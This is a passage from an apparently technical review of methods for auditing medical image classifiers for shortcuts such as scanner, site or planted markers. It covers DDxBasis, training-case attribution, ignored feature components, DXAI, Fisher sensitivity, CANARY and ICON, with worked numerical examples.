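- Within a class, concepts on the same pole tend to appear together, and concepts on opposite poles tend to appear in different images.
- Three models trained from different random starting points agree on the axes.

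The agreement between models depends on training them to agree. The worst-matched skin axis had a correlation between models of 0.83 with this training and 0.19 without it.

The axes always add up to the class score because the memberships of each concept add up to 1. This would be true of any grouping, even a random one, so the exact sum guarantees that no evidence is missing but not that an axis corresponds to a medical finding. Because the sum is exact, grouping does not reduce accuracy. On skin lesions, DDxBasis reached a balanced accuracy of 86.1%, compared with 71.1% for a linear classifier on the encoder's last layer.

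### What the descriptor residual holds

DDxBasis includes an image generator that illustrates each axis by redrawing an image with its position on that axis shifted. The classifier then scores the new version. In tests on blood and bone marrow cells, these edits moved images 4 to 14 times as far along the chosen axis as along the others.

To redraw an image realistically, the generator also needs general context, such as the look of a particular device or site, which the descriptor residual supplies. One part of the residual learns to track the changes in colour cast, tone and zoom that the researchers apply to training images, and the rest can hold any other context. A penalty applies if the diagnosis explains more than 5% of the residual's variance, to keep the residual from becoming a second, hidden record of the diagnosis.

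The descriptor residual never enters the class score, but the look a device gives its images can still affect that score. DDxBasis computes both the residual and the score from the same 144 concepts, so a concept that responds to a scanner's colour cast can add evidence for melanoma and also affect the residual. The descriptor residual is therefore different from the ignored part.

### A green dot planted on melanomas

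To test whether the axes can expose a shortcut, Huang and colleagues drew a green dot at a random position on some of the skin images used for training. In the strong version, the dot had a radius of 10 pixels and appeared on 90% of melanomas and 5% of other lesions. In the weak version, it had a radius of 6 pixels and appeared on 80% of melanomas and 10% of other lesions.

Both models learned the shortcut. When the researchers moved the dots onto other classes in the test images, balanced accuracy fell by 25.1 points for the model trained with the strong dot and 11.5 points for the one trained with the weak dot. A model trained without dots scored 84.6% with the original placement and 84.9% with the reversed one.

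The researchers then showed each model the same images with and without the dot. They measured how much the dot raised the melanoma score relative to the average score of the other classes. Since the scores are sums over axes, this rise also divides exactly among the axes. One pole of one axis accounted for 83% of the rise for the strong dot and 74% for the weak dot.

The dot was much harder to find among the individual concepts. Its evidence was spread out, with 80% of it in 12 of the 144 concepts, which came from all 12 layers, and less than 10% in the strongest. Models trained from different random starting points also used mostly different concepts for the dot.

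The researchers removed the marker axis by replacing its evidence in every image with the average over the training images, then readjusting the constants for each class.

| | Strong dot | Weak dot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with reversed dots | 58.1% | 75.3% |
| Accuracy with reversed dots, marker axis removed | 78.0% | 80.5% |
| Effect of removing the marker axis on images without dots | +1.6 points | +1.2 points |
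| Effect of removing the best other axis on reversed images | −1.2 points | −0.6 points |

Removing the marker axis recovered about four fifths of the lost accuracy for the strong dot, but less than half for the weak one. Some of the dot's evidence was on other axes, which probably explains part of the remaining loss. The small gain on images without dots suggests that the marker axis contained little medical evidence that the model needed.

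This test was easier than a real audit because the researchers knew about the dot and could add or remove it. To name the marker pole, they used MedSigLIP, a medical model that measures how well a text matches an image. MedSigLIP ranked "a green dot" first for all three models, ahead of every clinical term and five other dot colours. But the list of possible names included "a green dot", which an auditor who did not suspect a dot might have left out.

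### Searching for real acquisition shortcuts

To look for shortcuts that nobody planted, Huang and colleagues compared the information recorded with images near one pole of an axis to that recorded with images of the same class near the other pole. They flagged an axis if the variable that differed most was unrelated to the disease, such as how or where the image was taken, and the difference was at least half a standard deviation.

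This flagged five axes. Two chest axes tracked whether the X-rays passed through the patient from back to front (PA) or front to back (AP). Staff take AP films at the bedside of sicker patients, and these films make the heart look larger. A third chest axis tracked the film's rotation, a bone marrow axis tracked how crowded the cells were, and a skin axis tracked whether doctors had removed the lesion or only followed it up.

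A flag does not prove that the classifier relies on the variable, so the researchers also measured how well the classifier ranks cases that go with or against the link between the variable and the disease. If a disease is more common in AP films, the "with" comparison measures how well the classifier ranks ill patients with AP films above healthy patients with PA films, and the "against" comparison swaps the film types.

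Suppose a classifier gives 2 points for signs of the disease and 1 point for an AP film. In the "with" comparison, ill patients score 3 and healthy patients score 0. In the "against" comparison, ill patients score 2 and healthy patients score 1. Other influences also change the scores, so the smaller difference makes ranking errors more likely and lowers the AUROC. The researchers decided in advance that a gap of at least 0.05 between the two AUROCs would count as reliance.

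| Variable | AUROC with the link | AUROC against the link | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| View position, chest | 0.881 | 0.656 | 0.225 (0.210 to 0.242) |
| Film rotation, chest | 0.821 | 0.775 | 0.046 (0.030 to 0.062) |
| Removed or followed up, skin | 0.983 | 0.963 | 0.020 (0.003 to 0.037) |
| Crowding, bone marrow | 0.984 | 0.977 | 0.007 (0.004 to 0.010) |

By this test, the classifier relied on view position but not on the other variables. The result for film rotation is borderline because its interval extends above 0.05.

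Rotated films have black corners, which the researchers could change without altering the anatomy. They filled the corners with the brightness of the film's border, which reduced the black area from 4.6% to 0.2% of the film, but the gap rose from 0.046 to 0.051. The classifier was therefore not relying on the corners, and the gap must come from something else in these films.

The same may be true of part of the gap for view position. AP films come from sicker patients, so a patient without the disease in question may have another condition that looks similar. This would make the "against" comparison harder even for a classifier that ignored the view. The gap of 0.225 is large enough to be a serious warning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of view position, because the researchers could not change the view while keeping the anatomy the same.

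The flagged axes can also contain medical information. When Huang and colleagues examined only PA films, which all share the same view, they named one of the two view axes "hyperinflation" (overexpanded lungs). Removing the whole axis could therefore remove signs of disease along with the shortcut. The researchers did not try to correct the reliance on view position.

### The names come afterwards

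The main weakness of DDxBasis is that the names of the poles are interpretations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an axis may not correspond to a single clinical variable and that no clinicians have checked the names without knowing the model's answers. The "hyperinflation" axis also shows that a name can change with the images used to choose it, even if the classifier stays the same.

The researchers answer that the names do not affect the diagnosis. A wrong name can mislead the reader, but the axis still contributes the same amount to the score. They also limit the possible names. A vision–language model, which compares images with text, scores the training images for each term on a fixed list. A term can name a pole only in classes where the model recognises the finding with an AUROC of at least 0.7. The researchers then compare images of the same class near opposite poles, so that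 the term describes a finding and not simply the diagnosis. The difference must be statistically significant and appear again in the validation images.

For skin lesions, the researchers could check five names against structures that dermatologists had marked in other images, and four matched. But all five checks concerned the same term, "pigment network", on different axes, so they provide little evidence about the other names. The mismatch was on the axis that separates removed lesions from followed-up ones, where "pigment network" described one pole when the researchers compared images within classes and the opposite pole when they compared images between classes. For blood cells, all five names they could check agreed with the known stages of cell development.

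Finding the same difference in the validation images makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out an error that the vision–language model makes repeatedly. For example, if the model mistook the larger heart in AP films for heart disease, it would make the same mistake in both sets of images.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that such errors can be serious in classifiers that learn their concepts from a vision–language model. They used artificial images of shapes with known concepts, such as "striped" or "blue". A classifier using concept labels from the vision–language model CLIP identified 99% of the objects correctly, but only 56% of its concept predictions were right. When they replaced its last step with the correct rule for turning concepts into objects, its accuracy in identifying objects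 fell to 54%, because the original last step had learned to work with concepts that did not mean what their names suggested.

Random errors did much less harm because, unlike errors that depend on the content of the image, they averaged out during training. When Schmalwasser and colleagues randomly changed 25% of the correct labels, the concept predictions were still 98% accurate.

DDxBasis is less exposed to this problem because it does not train on such labels. But the results show that a classifier's accuracy is no evidence that its concepts are named correctly.

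### Supporting and opposing training cases

Another approach divides a decision among training cases, which avoids having to name concepts. *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that choose between actions, such as a low, medium or high bid for electricity. The payoff rᵢ(a) of every action a is known for each training case i. For diagnosis, we could set the payoff to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

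The method takes the features φ that the trained network computes in its last hidden layer and fits a linear model that predicts the payoffs from them. The model's score for a new input x is then a weighted sum of the training payoffs:

Q(x, a) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) rᵢ(a)

αᵢ(x) = φ(xᵢ)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(x)

Here Φ contains the features of all training cases. The coefficient αᵢ(x) depends on how the features of case i relate to those of the new input, and it is the same for every action. When we compare actions a and b, case i contributes

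αᵢ(x) × (rᵢ(a) − rᵢ(b))

A positive contribution supports a over b, and a negative one opposes it. In the diagnosis example, a melanoma with a coefficient of 0.02 would add 0.02 to the preference for melanoma over mole, while a mole with the same coefficient would subtract 0.02.

In one of the bidding decisions, the fitted model scored a low bid 7.99 higher than a medium one. One opposing case had a coefficient of 0.0057, and its payoff was 70.2 lower for the low bid, so it contributed −0.40. Yan and colleagues list three supporting and three opposing cases for this decision. Together these six contribute −0.70, but the thousands of other training cases contribute +8.70, so the model chose the low bid. A short list of cases can therefore mislead readers about why a model made its choice.

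The validity of this method depends on what we want to conclude:

- **The contributions add up.** The formula above requires at least as many training cases as features and no redundant features. The experiments used a slightly modified formula that works without these conditions. In both versions, the sum is exact for the fitted linear model but not for the original network.
- **The network makes the same choice.** This is certain if the fitted model's preferred action leads every other action by more than twice the largest difference between the two models' scores. At worst, the network scores the winner lower by that difference and a rival higher by the same amount. In the bidding example, the largest difference was 1.29, so the lead of 7.99 was sufficient. Between 80% and 96% of the inputs met this condition, depending on the task.
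- **The coefficients measure relevance.** In case-based decision theory, people judge an action by its results in similar past cases, and the weight of a case cannot be negative. All 250 bidding inputs that the researchers examined had negative coefficients, so this interpretation failed every time. With a negative coefficient, a past melanoma would count against a diagnosis of melanoma.

The contributions also do not predict how the preference would change if a case were removed. When Yan and colleagues removed the ten strongest supporting cases and refitted the linear model, the preference hardly changed, and the effect was not clearly different from that of removing random cases. They kept the network's features fixed, although the removed cases had helped to shape them. The experiments used small networks and tabular data, so they do not show whether the method would reveal reliance on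 the scanner or hospital as a shortcut.

Some evidence from photographs suggests that training cases can expose a shortcut. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to the training images of sheep, then trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such image, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep because there was no square to highlight.

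Bacha and George instead looked for training images that strongly influenced the prediction. For each training image, they calculated how the network's weights would change to reduce its error on that image, and whether this change would also reduce its error on the test image. The most influential images contained sheep with the red square. A second map showed which pixels made these training images influential, and it highlighted the square. As the researchers added the square to more of the training images, the network recognised fewer sheep in images without it, and the square became more important in the maps.

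## What the score ignores and what the named concepts leave unexplained

Supporting and opposing evidence account for what moves a score. An audit also has to cover any features the network computes that don't affect its score, such as the trace of a scanner, and any variation in the score that the auditor's list of concepts doesn't explain. The features that don't affect the score are easiest to identify at the last layer, where the weights alone determine which they are.

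### Features at right angles to the weights

In most classifiers the last layer is linear. For a single score with weights w, we can split any list of features f into two parts:

f₁ = (w·f / w·w) w
f₂ = f − f₁

Here w·f is the sum of the products of matching numbers in w and f. The part f₁ lies along the weights and produces the whole score apart from the constant. The part f₂ is at right angles to the weights, so w·f₂ = 0 and f₂ has no effect on the score.

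Suppose a classifier has two features with weights 3 and 4 and a constant of zero. The table shows the same patient on three scanners.

| | Features | Part along the weights | Part at right angles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scanner | (2, 1) | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | 10 |
| Second scanner | (6, −2) | (1.2, 1.6) | (4.8, −3.6) | 10 |
| Third scanner | (6, −1) | (1.68, 2.24) | (4.32, −3.24) | 14 |

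The first two scanners give very different features but the same score. A probe could easily tell the scanners apart, so the difference is encoded, but the last layer does not use it. The layer uses both features, since both have large weights, and ignores only a particular combination of the two.

The third scanner's features also differ from the first's mostly at right angles to the weights. Only about 3% of the squared difference lies along the weights, but that part raises the score by 4. A scanner signal can therefore be almost entirely in the ignored part and still act as a shortcut.

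A layer with several classes has one set of weights for each class, and only feature directions at right angles to all of these sets have no effect on any score. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so at least 1,048 independent directions don't affect the scores from its last layer. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so only one direction affects them.

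This split applies only to the layer being analyzed. If earlier layers combined the scanner's trace with the lesion's texture, the trace may already have changed the part along the weights. Testing the whole network requires changing the image.

Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it SING*, examined what image content ends up in the ignored part. They removed this part from the features of photographs, which left the class scores unchanged. They then used a trained linear map to translate the features, with and without the ignored part, into those of the vision–language model CLIP, and measured whether the removal had moved them closer to or further from a description such as "an image of a jellyfish".

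Removing the ignored part hardly changed the match with the correct class for a vision transformer pretrained without labels. For ResNet-50, the match changed more, and the size of the change varied between classes. ResNet-50 therefore seems to compute information about the class that its last layer does not use. Yadid and colleagues suggest that it may also rely on spurious cues, but unused information is not evidence of this, since a network can leave useful information unused without relying on a shortcut. The result also depends on CLIP, whose concept labels Schmalwasser and colleagues found unreliable in their own experiments.

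### Neutral images and insensitive directions

A list of ignored features is hard to interpret, so some methods split the image instead. In *DXAI*, Kadar and Gilboa (2024) call an image class-agnostic if the classifier gives every class the same probability. The class-agnostic part of a photograph is the class-agnostic image most similar to it, and the class-distinct part is what remains after subtracting that image from the photograph.

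The class-agnostic part can include features the classifier responds to, as well as those it ignores. Suppose an X-ray shows a sign of disease, and a scanner trace lowers the score by exactly as much as the sign raises it. With two classes, the probabilities are already equal, so the whole X-ray is class-agnostic and its class-distinct part is empty, even though the classifier responds to both the sign and the trace.

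Searching directly for the nearest neutral image mostly produces changes that look like noise. DXAI therefore trains several image generators whose outputs add up to the photograph. One generator produces the class-distinct part and the others produce the rest. During training, the method mixes the other generators' outputs for the correct class with their outputs for another class chosen at random. The mixture must still look like the photograph. This pushes these generators to produce the same content for both classes and leaves the first generator to produce what differs.

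When the method draws the alternative class, it sets the class-distinct part to zero. Kadar and Gilboa chose this to avoid explanations that subtract something from the image, which they consider less intuitive. This choice also discourages one way of showing opposing evidence.

DXAI is most useful when a cue covers the whole image, as scanner grain does. One experiment used clean photographs of faces as one class and photographs with added noise as the other. Ordinary attribution maps highlighted scattered regions, but DXAI placed the noise in the class-distinct part.

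The researchers also subtracted the class-distinct part step by step. On brain scans with and without tumours, the classifier's accuracy averaged 0.649 over the steps, compared with at least 0.928 when they weighted the pixels by an attribution map instead. However, this test favours DXAI, because DXAI trains its generators to change the classification, while the other methods only rank pixels. In the main experiments, the classifier being explained was also trained together with the generators, although the researchers report similar trends for a separate ResNet-18. The final images were not exactly neutral, and sometimes overshot towards another class.

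Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, split a medical image at right angles without training anything new. They use the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes to an image x affect the classifier's probabilities:

F(x) = Σ_c p_c g_c g_cᵀ

Here p_c is the probability of class c and g_c is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the pixels. The method finds the directions of change with the largest effect and splits the image into the part along these directions, called the sensitive component, and the part at right angles to them, called the complement.

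With two classes, the matrix simplifies. If s is the difference between the class scores, then

F(x) = p₁p₂ ∇s ∇sᵀ

so the only sensitive direction is the gradient of s. The gradient appears twice in the product, which makes the matrix identical for s and −s. It therefore indicates how sensitive the classifier is to a change, but not which class the change favours.

Sengupta and Anastasio warn that features in the complement are not necessarily "globally irrelevant", because the matrix describes only very small changes to one image. Suppose s = x₁x₂, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0. The gradient is (0, 3), so x₁ belongs entirely to the complement. But x₁ determines how much x₂ matters, and once x₂ is nonzero, changing x₁ also changes the score. With more than two classes, the complement can also contain directions in which even very small changes affect the probabilities, though less strongly than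 in the selected directions.

In simulated brain scans with a faint artificial spot, the sensitive component was concentrated around the spot and the complement contained mainly background. Two networks that detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays were about equally accurate, but the sensitive component lay mainly near the edges of the heart in VGG16 and was more spread out in ResNet18. This difference alone does not show that either network uses a less suitable cue.

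Replacing 1% to 3% of the pixels with noise did much more damage when the pixels came from the strongest part of the sensitive component than when they came from the weakest part of the complement. The ratio of the damage in the two cases was higher than for six attribution methods on every task. But when the researchers changed the images slightly to mislead the networks, the sensitive components for the X-rays and for a set of retinal scans barely correlated with the original ones. They take this as a sign that the method follows the classifier's local behaviour. It also means that an auditor's map of one scan may not hold for a slightly different scan.

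### Confident errors that leave a trace in the features

Features that have little effect on an answer can still help to predict whether the answer is correct. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026), the method CANARY uses these features to find errors that a classifier makes with high confidence. The usual way to find errors is to distrust answers with a low top probability, but this misses wrong answers with a high one.

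CANARY finds the 512 directions in which the features of correctly labelled training images vary most, and removes them from every image's features. For a new image, it measures the distance from what remains to the 100th nearest remainder among training images in the predicted class. It then combines this distance with the classifier's top probability, using a weight chosen on ordinary validation images.

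Shin and Kim tested the method on five networks, each with 77 sets of altered or unusual photographs. On their main measure of how well a score ranks errors below correct answers, CANARY did at least as well as the top probability in 382 of the 385 combinations. The gains were small. The average AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect answers rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for a vision transformer and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4, the network whose top probability was least reliable.

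CANARY forms the feature residual by removing directions according to how much the features vary, not according to the last layer's weights, so the residual is not exactly the part at right angles to those weights. The vision transformer has 768 features and 1,000 classes, so its last layer may use every direction, including those in the residual. For each image, very small changes to the features affect the top probability along only one direction, but that direction differs between images.

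Shin and Kim did not test medical images. A scan from an unfamiliar machine might have an unusual residual and trigger a warning, but a scanner shortcut learned from the training data might not, because the residual would look typical of the predicted class. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect an error when the image's residual looks typical of the wrong class.

### Linear probes and concept activation vectors

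The methods above describe the remainder but don't identify what it contains. An auditor who suspects that the classifier relies on a particular concept, such as the scanner or the patient's sex, usually starts with a linear probe or a concept activation vector.

A linear probe can show that a network encodes a concept, but not that the network relies on it. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that probes can identify the imaging site from the features of brain MRI networks even before pretraining. An untrained network cannot have learned a shortcut, so in this case the probe's success must come from the images and the structure of the network.

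A concept activation vector is a direction in feature space that represents a concept. The classic version trains a linear classifier to separate images with the concept from images without it, and uses the direction that separates them. A newer version subtracts the average features of images without the concept from the average features of images with it. The auditor then calculates whether a small step in this direction would raise the class score of each image. If the score would rise for 90% of images, the concept seems to support the class. If it would rise for only 10%, the concept seems to oppose the class, and 50% suggests no consistent effect.

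This test comes closer to measuring reliance than a probe does, because it uses the network's response. But the results can vary with the example images and between layers, and they also depend on which concepts occur together. Rane and colleagues describe an experiment with photographs of celebrities in which beards and neckties appeared almost only on men. The vectors for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in nearly the same direction, and when researchers used the necktie vector to edit photographs, moustaches appeared as well.

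Both tools examine one concept at a time. If a network relies only on sex and sex is correlated with income, income will also receive a high score. Rane and colleagues designed ICON to examine all the concepts together.

### How ICON divides the variance

ICON uses a set of images that the network was not trained on. One table lists the named concepts and the outcome for each image, and another lists the features from one layer. ICON rescales every column to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then takes four steps:

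1. It searches for a weighted sum of the features and a weighted sum of the concepts and outcome that have the largest possible covariance, meaning that they rise and fall together as strongly as possible. This technique is called partial least squares. The squares of each set of weights must add up to 1.
2. It subtracts from each table what the table's own weighted sum accounts for, then searches for the next pair in what is left. It stops when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
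3. It calculates how much of the layer's variance each feature sum carries, and how much of that the concepts and outcome can predict.
4. It divides the predicted variance among the concepts and the outcome, one after another, starting with the one that has the largest weight in the pair.

For the pair number i, the third step gives the share

shareᵢ = ‖γᵢ‖² Var(hᵢ) Rᵢ² / Var(H)

Here hᵢ is the weighted sum of features, γᵢ measures how strongly each feature varies with it, and Var(H) is the total variance of the layer. Rᵢ² is the fraction of the variance of hᵢ explained by a linear regression on all the concepts and the outcome. The feature sums are uncorrelated, so their variances add without overlap. The shares and the unexplained share add up to 1.

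The fourth step determines what happens to variance that several concepts could explain. Suppose a network's final score correlates at 0.8 with disease and 0.6 with the scanner, and disease and scanner correlate at 0.6 with each other. The table shows how different methods would divide the score's variance.

| Method | Disease | Scanner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each variable on its own (marginal R²) | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
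| Each variable added last (partial R²) | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley R²) | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| ICON | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.66 |

Disease and scanner together explain 0.66 of the variance, leaving 0.34 unexplained. Measuring each separately counts their shared variance twice, so the two seem to explain everything. Partial R² assigns the shared variance to neither. ICON assigns it to disease, which has the larger weight, and assigns the scanner only the 0.02 it adds.

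This rule reduces false alarms, but it can also make a real shortcut look small. A regression on the same numbers gives coefficients of 0.69 for disease and 0.19 for the scanner. If the images were split evenly between two scanners, and the regression described how the network works, switching scanners would move the score by 0.38 standard deviations. That could change some diagnoses, although ICON assigns the scanner only 2%. Rane and colleagues present the rule as a convention for screening, because no calculation can determine which of two correlated concepts should be credited with the variance they share.

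ICON's shares also have no sign, because variance is never negative. A scanner that raises the malignancy score gets the same share as one that lowers it by the same amount. The share measures how much of the variation goes along with a concept. To find the direction, the auditor needs the regression coefficient or, better, a test that changes the scanner.

### Tests with known answers

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on ToyBrains, a program that draws simple artificial images of brains. They controlled which variables affected the images and which affected the outcome. In a pool of 100 concepts, two were confounds that influenced both the image and the outcome, and 13 influenced only the image. The other 85 had no influence on the image, although many of them were correlated with concepts that did. They trained 90 networks and gave each method 30 concepts and 500 images per network.

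They compared each method's shares with the true ones, which they calculated from how the network's features change with each concept. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is complete disagreement.

| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the score | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| One layer before the score | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
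| Final score | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

ICON was clearly better inside the network, while partial R² was slightly better at the final score, a single number for which ordinary regression works well. ICON's error of 0.34 is still large, since it means ICON assigned about a third of the importance to the wrong concepts.

Most of ICON's advantage came from giving less importance to irrelevant concepts and estimating the confounds better. When an irrelevant concept had a correlation of 0.6 with a relevant one, the linear probe gave it 8 to 12 times as much importance as an uncorrelated irrelevant one, while ICON gave it at most 1.2 times as much. ICON's error levelled off at about 250 images, while partial R² needed about 5,000 to reach the same error one layer before the score.

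Before comparing the methods, the researchers rescaled each method's scores so that those for the named concepts and the outcome added up to 1. This removes the unexplained share, so the experiment does not test whether ICON estimates that share correctly. The rescaling also affects the comparison with probes and concept activation vectors, whose original scores are not shares of variance.

The choice of layer also matters in ToyBrains. Two layers before the score, the 13 concepts that affected only the image accounted for 72% to 84% of the true importance. At the final score they accounted for 1% or 2%, so the networks had encoded these concepts and then discarded them. A concept's large share inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it, because later layers may ignore the directions that encode it.

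The second experiment used photographs of skin lesions. Rane and colleagues drew the outline of a microscope lens on 0% to 90% of the melanoma images, trained a network on each of the ten versions, and audited all ten networks on the same images. As the networks relied more on the lens, its share of the final scores, calculated without the unexplained share, rose from about 0 to 43%. The networks' reliance, measured as the balanced accuracy they lost when the lens was absent, rose to 7.0 percentage points, so a share of 43% does not mean a similar loss of accuracy.

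In the network that had never seen the lens, the linear probe gave the lens up to 12% of the importance because the lens was correlated with melanoma in the audit images. ICON gave it less than 1% in the last two layers, even as this correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.94. In the early layers, ICON found the lens both in this network and in one trained with the lens on 40% of melanomas, but the lens's share remained large up to the final scores only in the second network.

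In another test, the researchers added a timestamp, which no network had seen during training, to images with the lens and audited the network trained on 40%. ICON again assigned the timestamp less than 1%, while the newer kind of concept activation vector assigned it about 9% and the classic kind between 0.5% and 11%.

Rane and colleagues treat the true importance of an artefact absent from training as zero. This is reasonable for a learned shortcut, but an unfamiliar object can also affect a network's output. The coloured patches that Nauta and colleagues pasted onto malignant lesions did this even when the training images contained no patches. The experiments with ICON therefore show that it avoids mistaking a correlation in the audit images for a learned shortcut, but they do not show that the networks were unaffected by the artefacts.

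### Two audits of brain MRI networks

To look for real shortcuts, the researchers audited two networks trained on brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They used 30 concepts, including sex, income, blood pressure, imaging site, scan date and the position of the scanner table.

One network distinguished people who often binge drink from people who never do with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In ICON's results, the share for sex grew from layer to layer and reached about 0.40 at the final score. Binge drinking explained almost nothing once ICON had accounted for sex. The linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it assigned importance to binge drinking, body mass index and past addiction too.

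To check this, Rane and colleagues trained a new network on participants among whom men and women were equally likely to binge drink. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so about two thirds of the first network's advantage over guessing disappeared. The rest might reflect a weak sign of drinking in the brain or another shortcut. A network with a different architecture, trained on the original data, also had a large share for sex, at about 0.46. The shortcut therefore probably comes from the data rather than the first network's design.

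The other network estimated a person's age, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers hope to use the difference between estimated and actual age, called the brain-age gap, as a sign of disease. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the estimates to age, and less than 1% to the other concepts combined. It found no substantial shortcut among those other concepts, which included the scanner settings. After age, the probe ranked employment status and sex highest.

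The researchers checked the five highest-ranked concepts from each method, eight in total, in two ways:

- They selected test participants so that a concept was no longer correlated with age, and compared the network's error with its error on a matched group in which the correlation remained. If the network used income as a stand-in for age, for example, its error should rise. They could do this for six of the eight concepts. The average error never changed by more than 0.069 years, and no change was statistically significant.
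- They predicted both the network's estimate and the concept from age and the other seven concepts, then tested whether the errors of the two predictions were correlated. A correlation means that the estimate depends on the concept in some way that the other variables do not explain. They found this for the date of the scan, reaction time and how often people drank alcohol, which were ICON's three highest-ranked concepts after age.

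The network's estimates thus had a small but detectable link to the date of the scan, which can reflect changes to the equipment. The first check was impossible for scan date because some combinations of age and date did not occur. Neither check covered the imaging site because neither method ranked it among its top five concepts.

These results are more reassuring for the age estimate than for the brain-age gap. Age explains 77% of the variance of the estimates, so much of the gap comes from the other 23%. The named concepts account for less than one of those 23 percentage points, leaving about 22 unexplained. If an unlisted scanner property contributed to the unexplained part, it could distort the gap without greatly affecting the accuracy of the age estimates.

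ICON also showed how the use of scanner information changed during training. Early on, scanner position was the most important named concept, although the named concepts together explained only a small part of the variance. As the estimates improved, age became dominant in the last two layers, and the scanner concepts remained visible only in earlier layers.

### What a large unexplained share can mean

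ICON does not show whether a large unexplained share comes from a concept missing from the list or from a listed concept that the network encodes nonlinearly.

A concept missing from the list may be a shortcut, such as an unrecorded scanner setting, but it may also be medically relevant. For example, a list with "tumour" as the outcome does not describe the tumour's size, shape or texture, all of which can change the score. In the skin cancer networks, the unexplained share was about 0.8 or more in every hidden layer the researchers examined. At the final scores, it was about 0.55 in the network trained without the lens and 0.42 in the one trained with the lens on 40% of melanomas. The network with the shortcut had the smaller share because the shortcut was on the list.

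ICON can miss a listed concept because partial least squares and the regressions detect only straight-line relationships. Suppose a scanner table has three equally common positions, −1, 0 and 1, and the score is the square of the position. The position determines the score, but their correlation is zero, so ICON counts all of the score's variance as unexplained. The same can happen if one scanner raises the score by 1 in men and lowers it by 1 in women, while a second scanner does the reverse. With equal numbers of men and women on each scanner, the average score is the same for both sexes and both scanners, so ICON attributes none of the variance to sex or scanner.

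A small unexplained share does not rule out reliance on an unlisted shortcut either. Suppose a network relies entirely on the scanner, which is missing from the list and has a correlation of 0.95 with disease in the audit images. ICON would attribute 0.95², or about 90%, of the score's variance to disease and leave only 10% unexplained. The network would appear to recognise the disease even though it used only the scanner. An audit on images in which disease and scanner are less strongly correlated would be more likely to reveal this.

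An auditor could distinguish a missing concept from one related nonlinearly to the final score by fitting a more flexible model that predicts the score from the same list of concepts. If this model explains much more of the variance on new images than the linear regression does, the list contained relevant information that ICON could not use. If it explains no more, a missing concept becomes more likely, and the images whose scores differ most from the predictions are a good place to look for it.

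## Testing medical image models for reliance on scanner and site

An auditor who knows which scanner or hospital produced each image can test directly whether a classifier relies on the image's source. This matters because a single attribution map rarely reveals this kind of shortcut.

### Why one map rarely shows a scanner signal

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, distinguish artefacts with a clear location, such as rulers and plasters on skin, from those without one, such as slight shifts in colour or brightness between scanners. A map can hardly show the second kind. Suppose a lesion adds 2.0 to a score and covers 50 of a map's 10,000 regions, while a scanner's colour shift adds 1.2 and covers all 10,000. The lesion then adds an average of 0.04 per region it covers, and the colour shift adds 0.00012. The colour shift is more than 300 times fainter on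 the map, although its total effect is more than half the lesion's.

A scanner can also change how anatomy looks, such as the contrast between grey and white matter in the brain. If a classifier relied on that contrast, the map would highlight brain tissue, just as it would for a classifier that had learned the disease. Pahde and colleagues warn that a network may represent spurious and valid features together, so covering up or deleting one can damage the other.

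Standard corrections don't remove all information about site from an image. *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* reports that networks could identify the site of a brain MRI scan after researchers had harmonised the brightness of the images, and even after they had removed all brightness information. Site is also often linked to diagnosis. *Machine Learning Recognizes Stages of Parkinson's Disease Using Magnetic Resonance Imaging* notes that patients and healthy participants in a large Parkinson's study were unevenly distributed across scanners, which can raise a classifier's accuracy.

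### Removing site from the internal features

One way to test whether a network relies on scanner or site is to remove that signal from its features and measure how much worse it performs. In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis* (2026), Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues did this for a network that detects Parkinson's disease from brain MRI scans. The scans came from nine sites and included 426 people with the disease and 409 without it. They trained a causal generative model to produce versions of the network's penultimate-layer activations with a chosen variable removed.

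Removing site lowered the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.65, which is a loss of more than a third of the network's advantage over guessing (0.5). Removing sex changed the AUROC by only 0.004. Vigneshwaran and colleagues conclude that the network used site but not sex as a shortcut.

Removing site information could also have removed information about the disease. Suppose a feature is on average 1 higher in patients than in healthy people, varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and is not affected by the site. Site A has 80 patients and 20 healthy people, and site B has the reverse. The feature's AUROC is 0.76. If we try to remove site information by subtracting each site's average, we subtract 0.6 more from the values at site A than from those at site B, only because site A has more patients. The AUROC falls to 0.67, although there was no shortcut to remove.

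A causal model can avoid this error by comparing people with the same diagnosis at different sites. In the example, it would find no difference and remove nothing. With real data, this comparison requires enough patients and healthy people at each site. The fall from 0.74 to 0.65 alone can't show how much of the loss came from removing a shortcut and how much from removing disease information.

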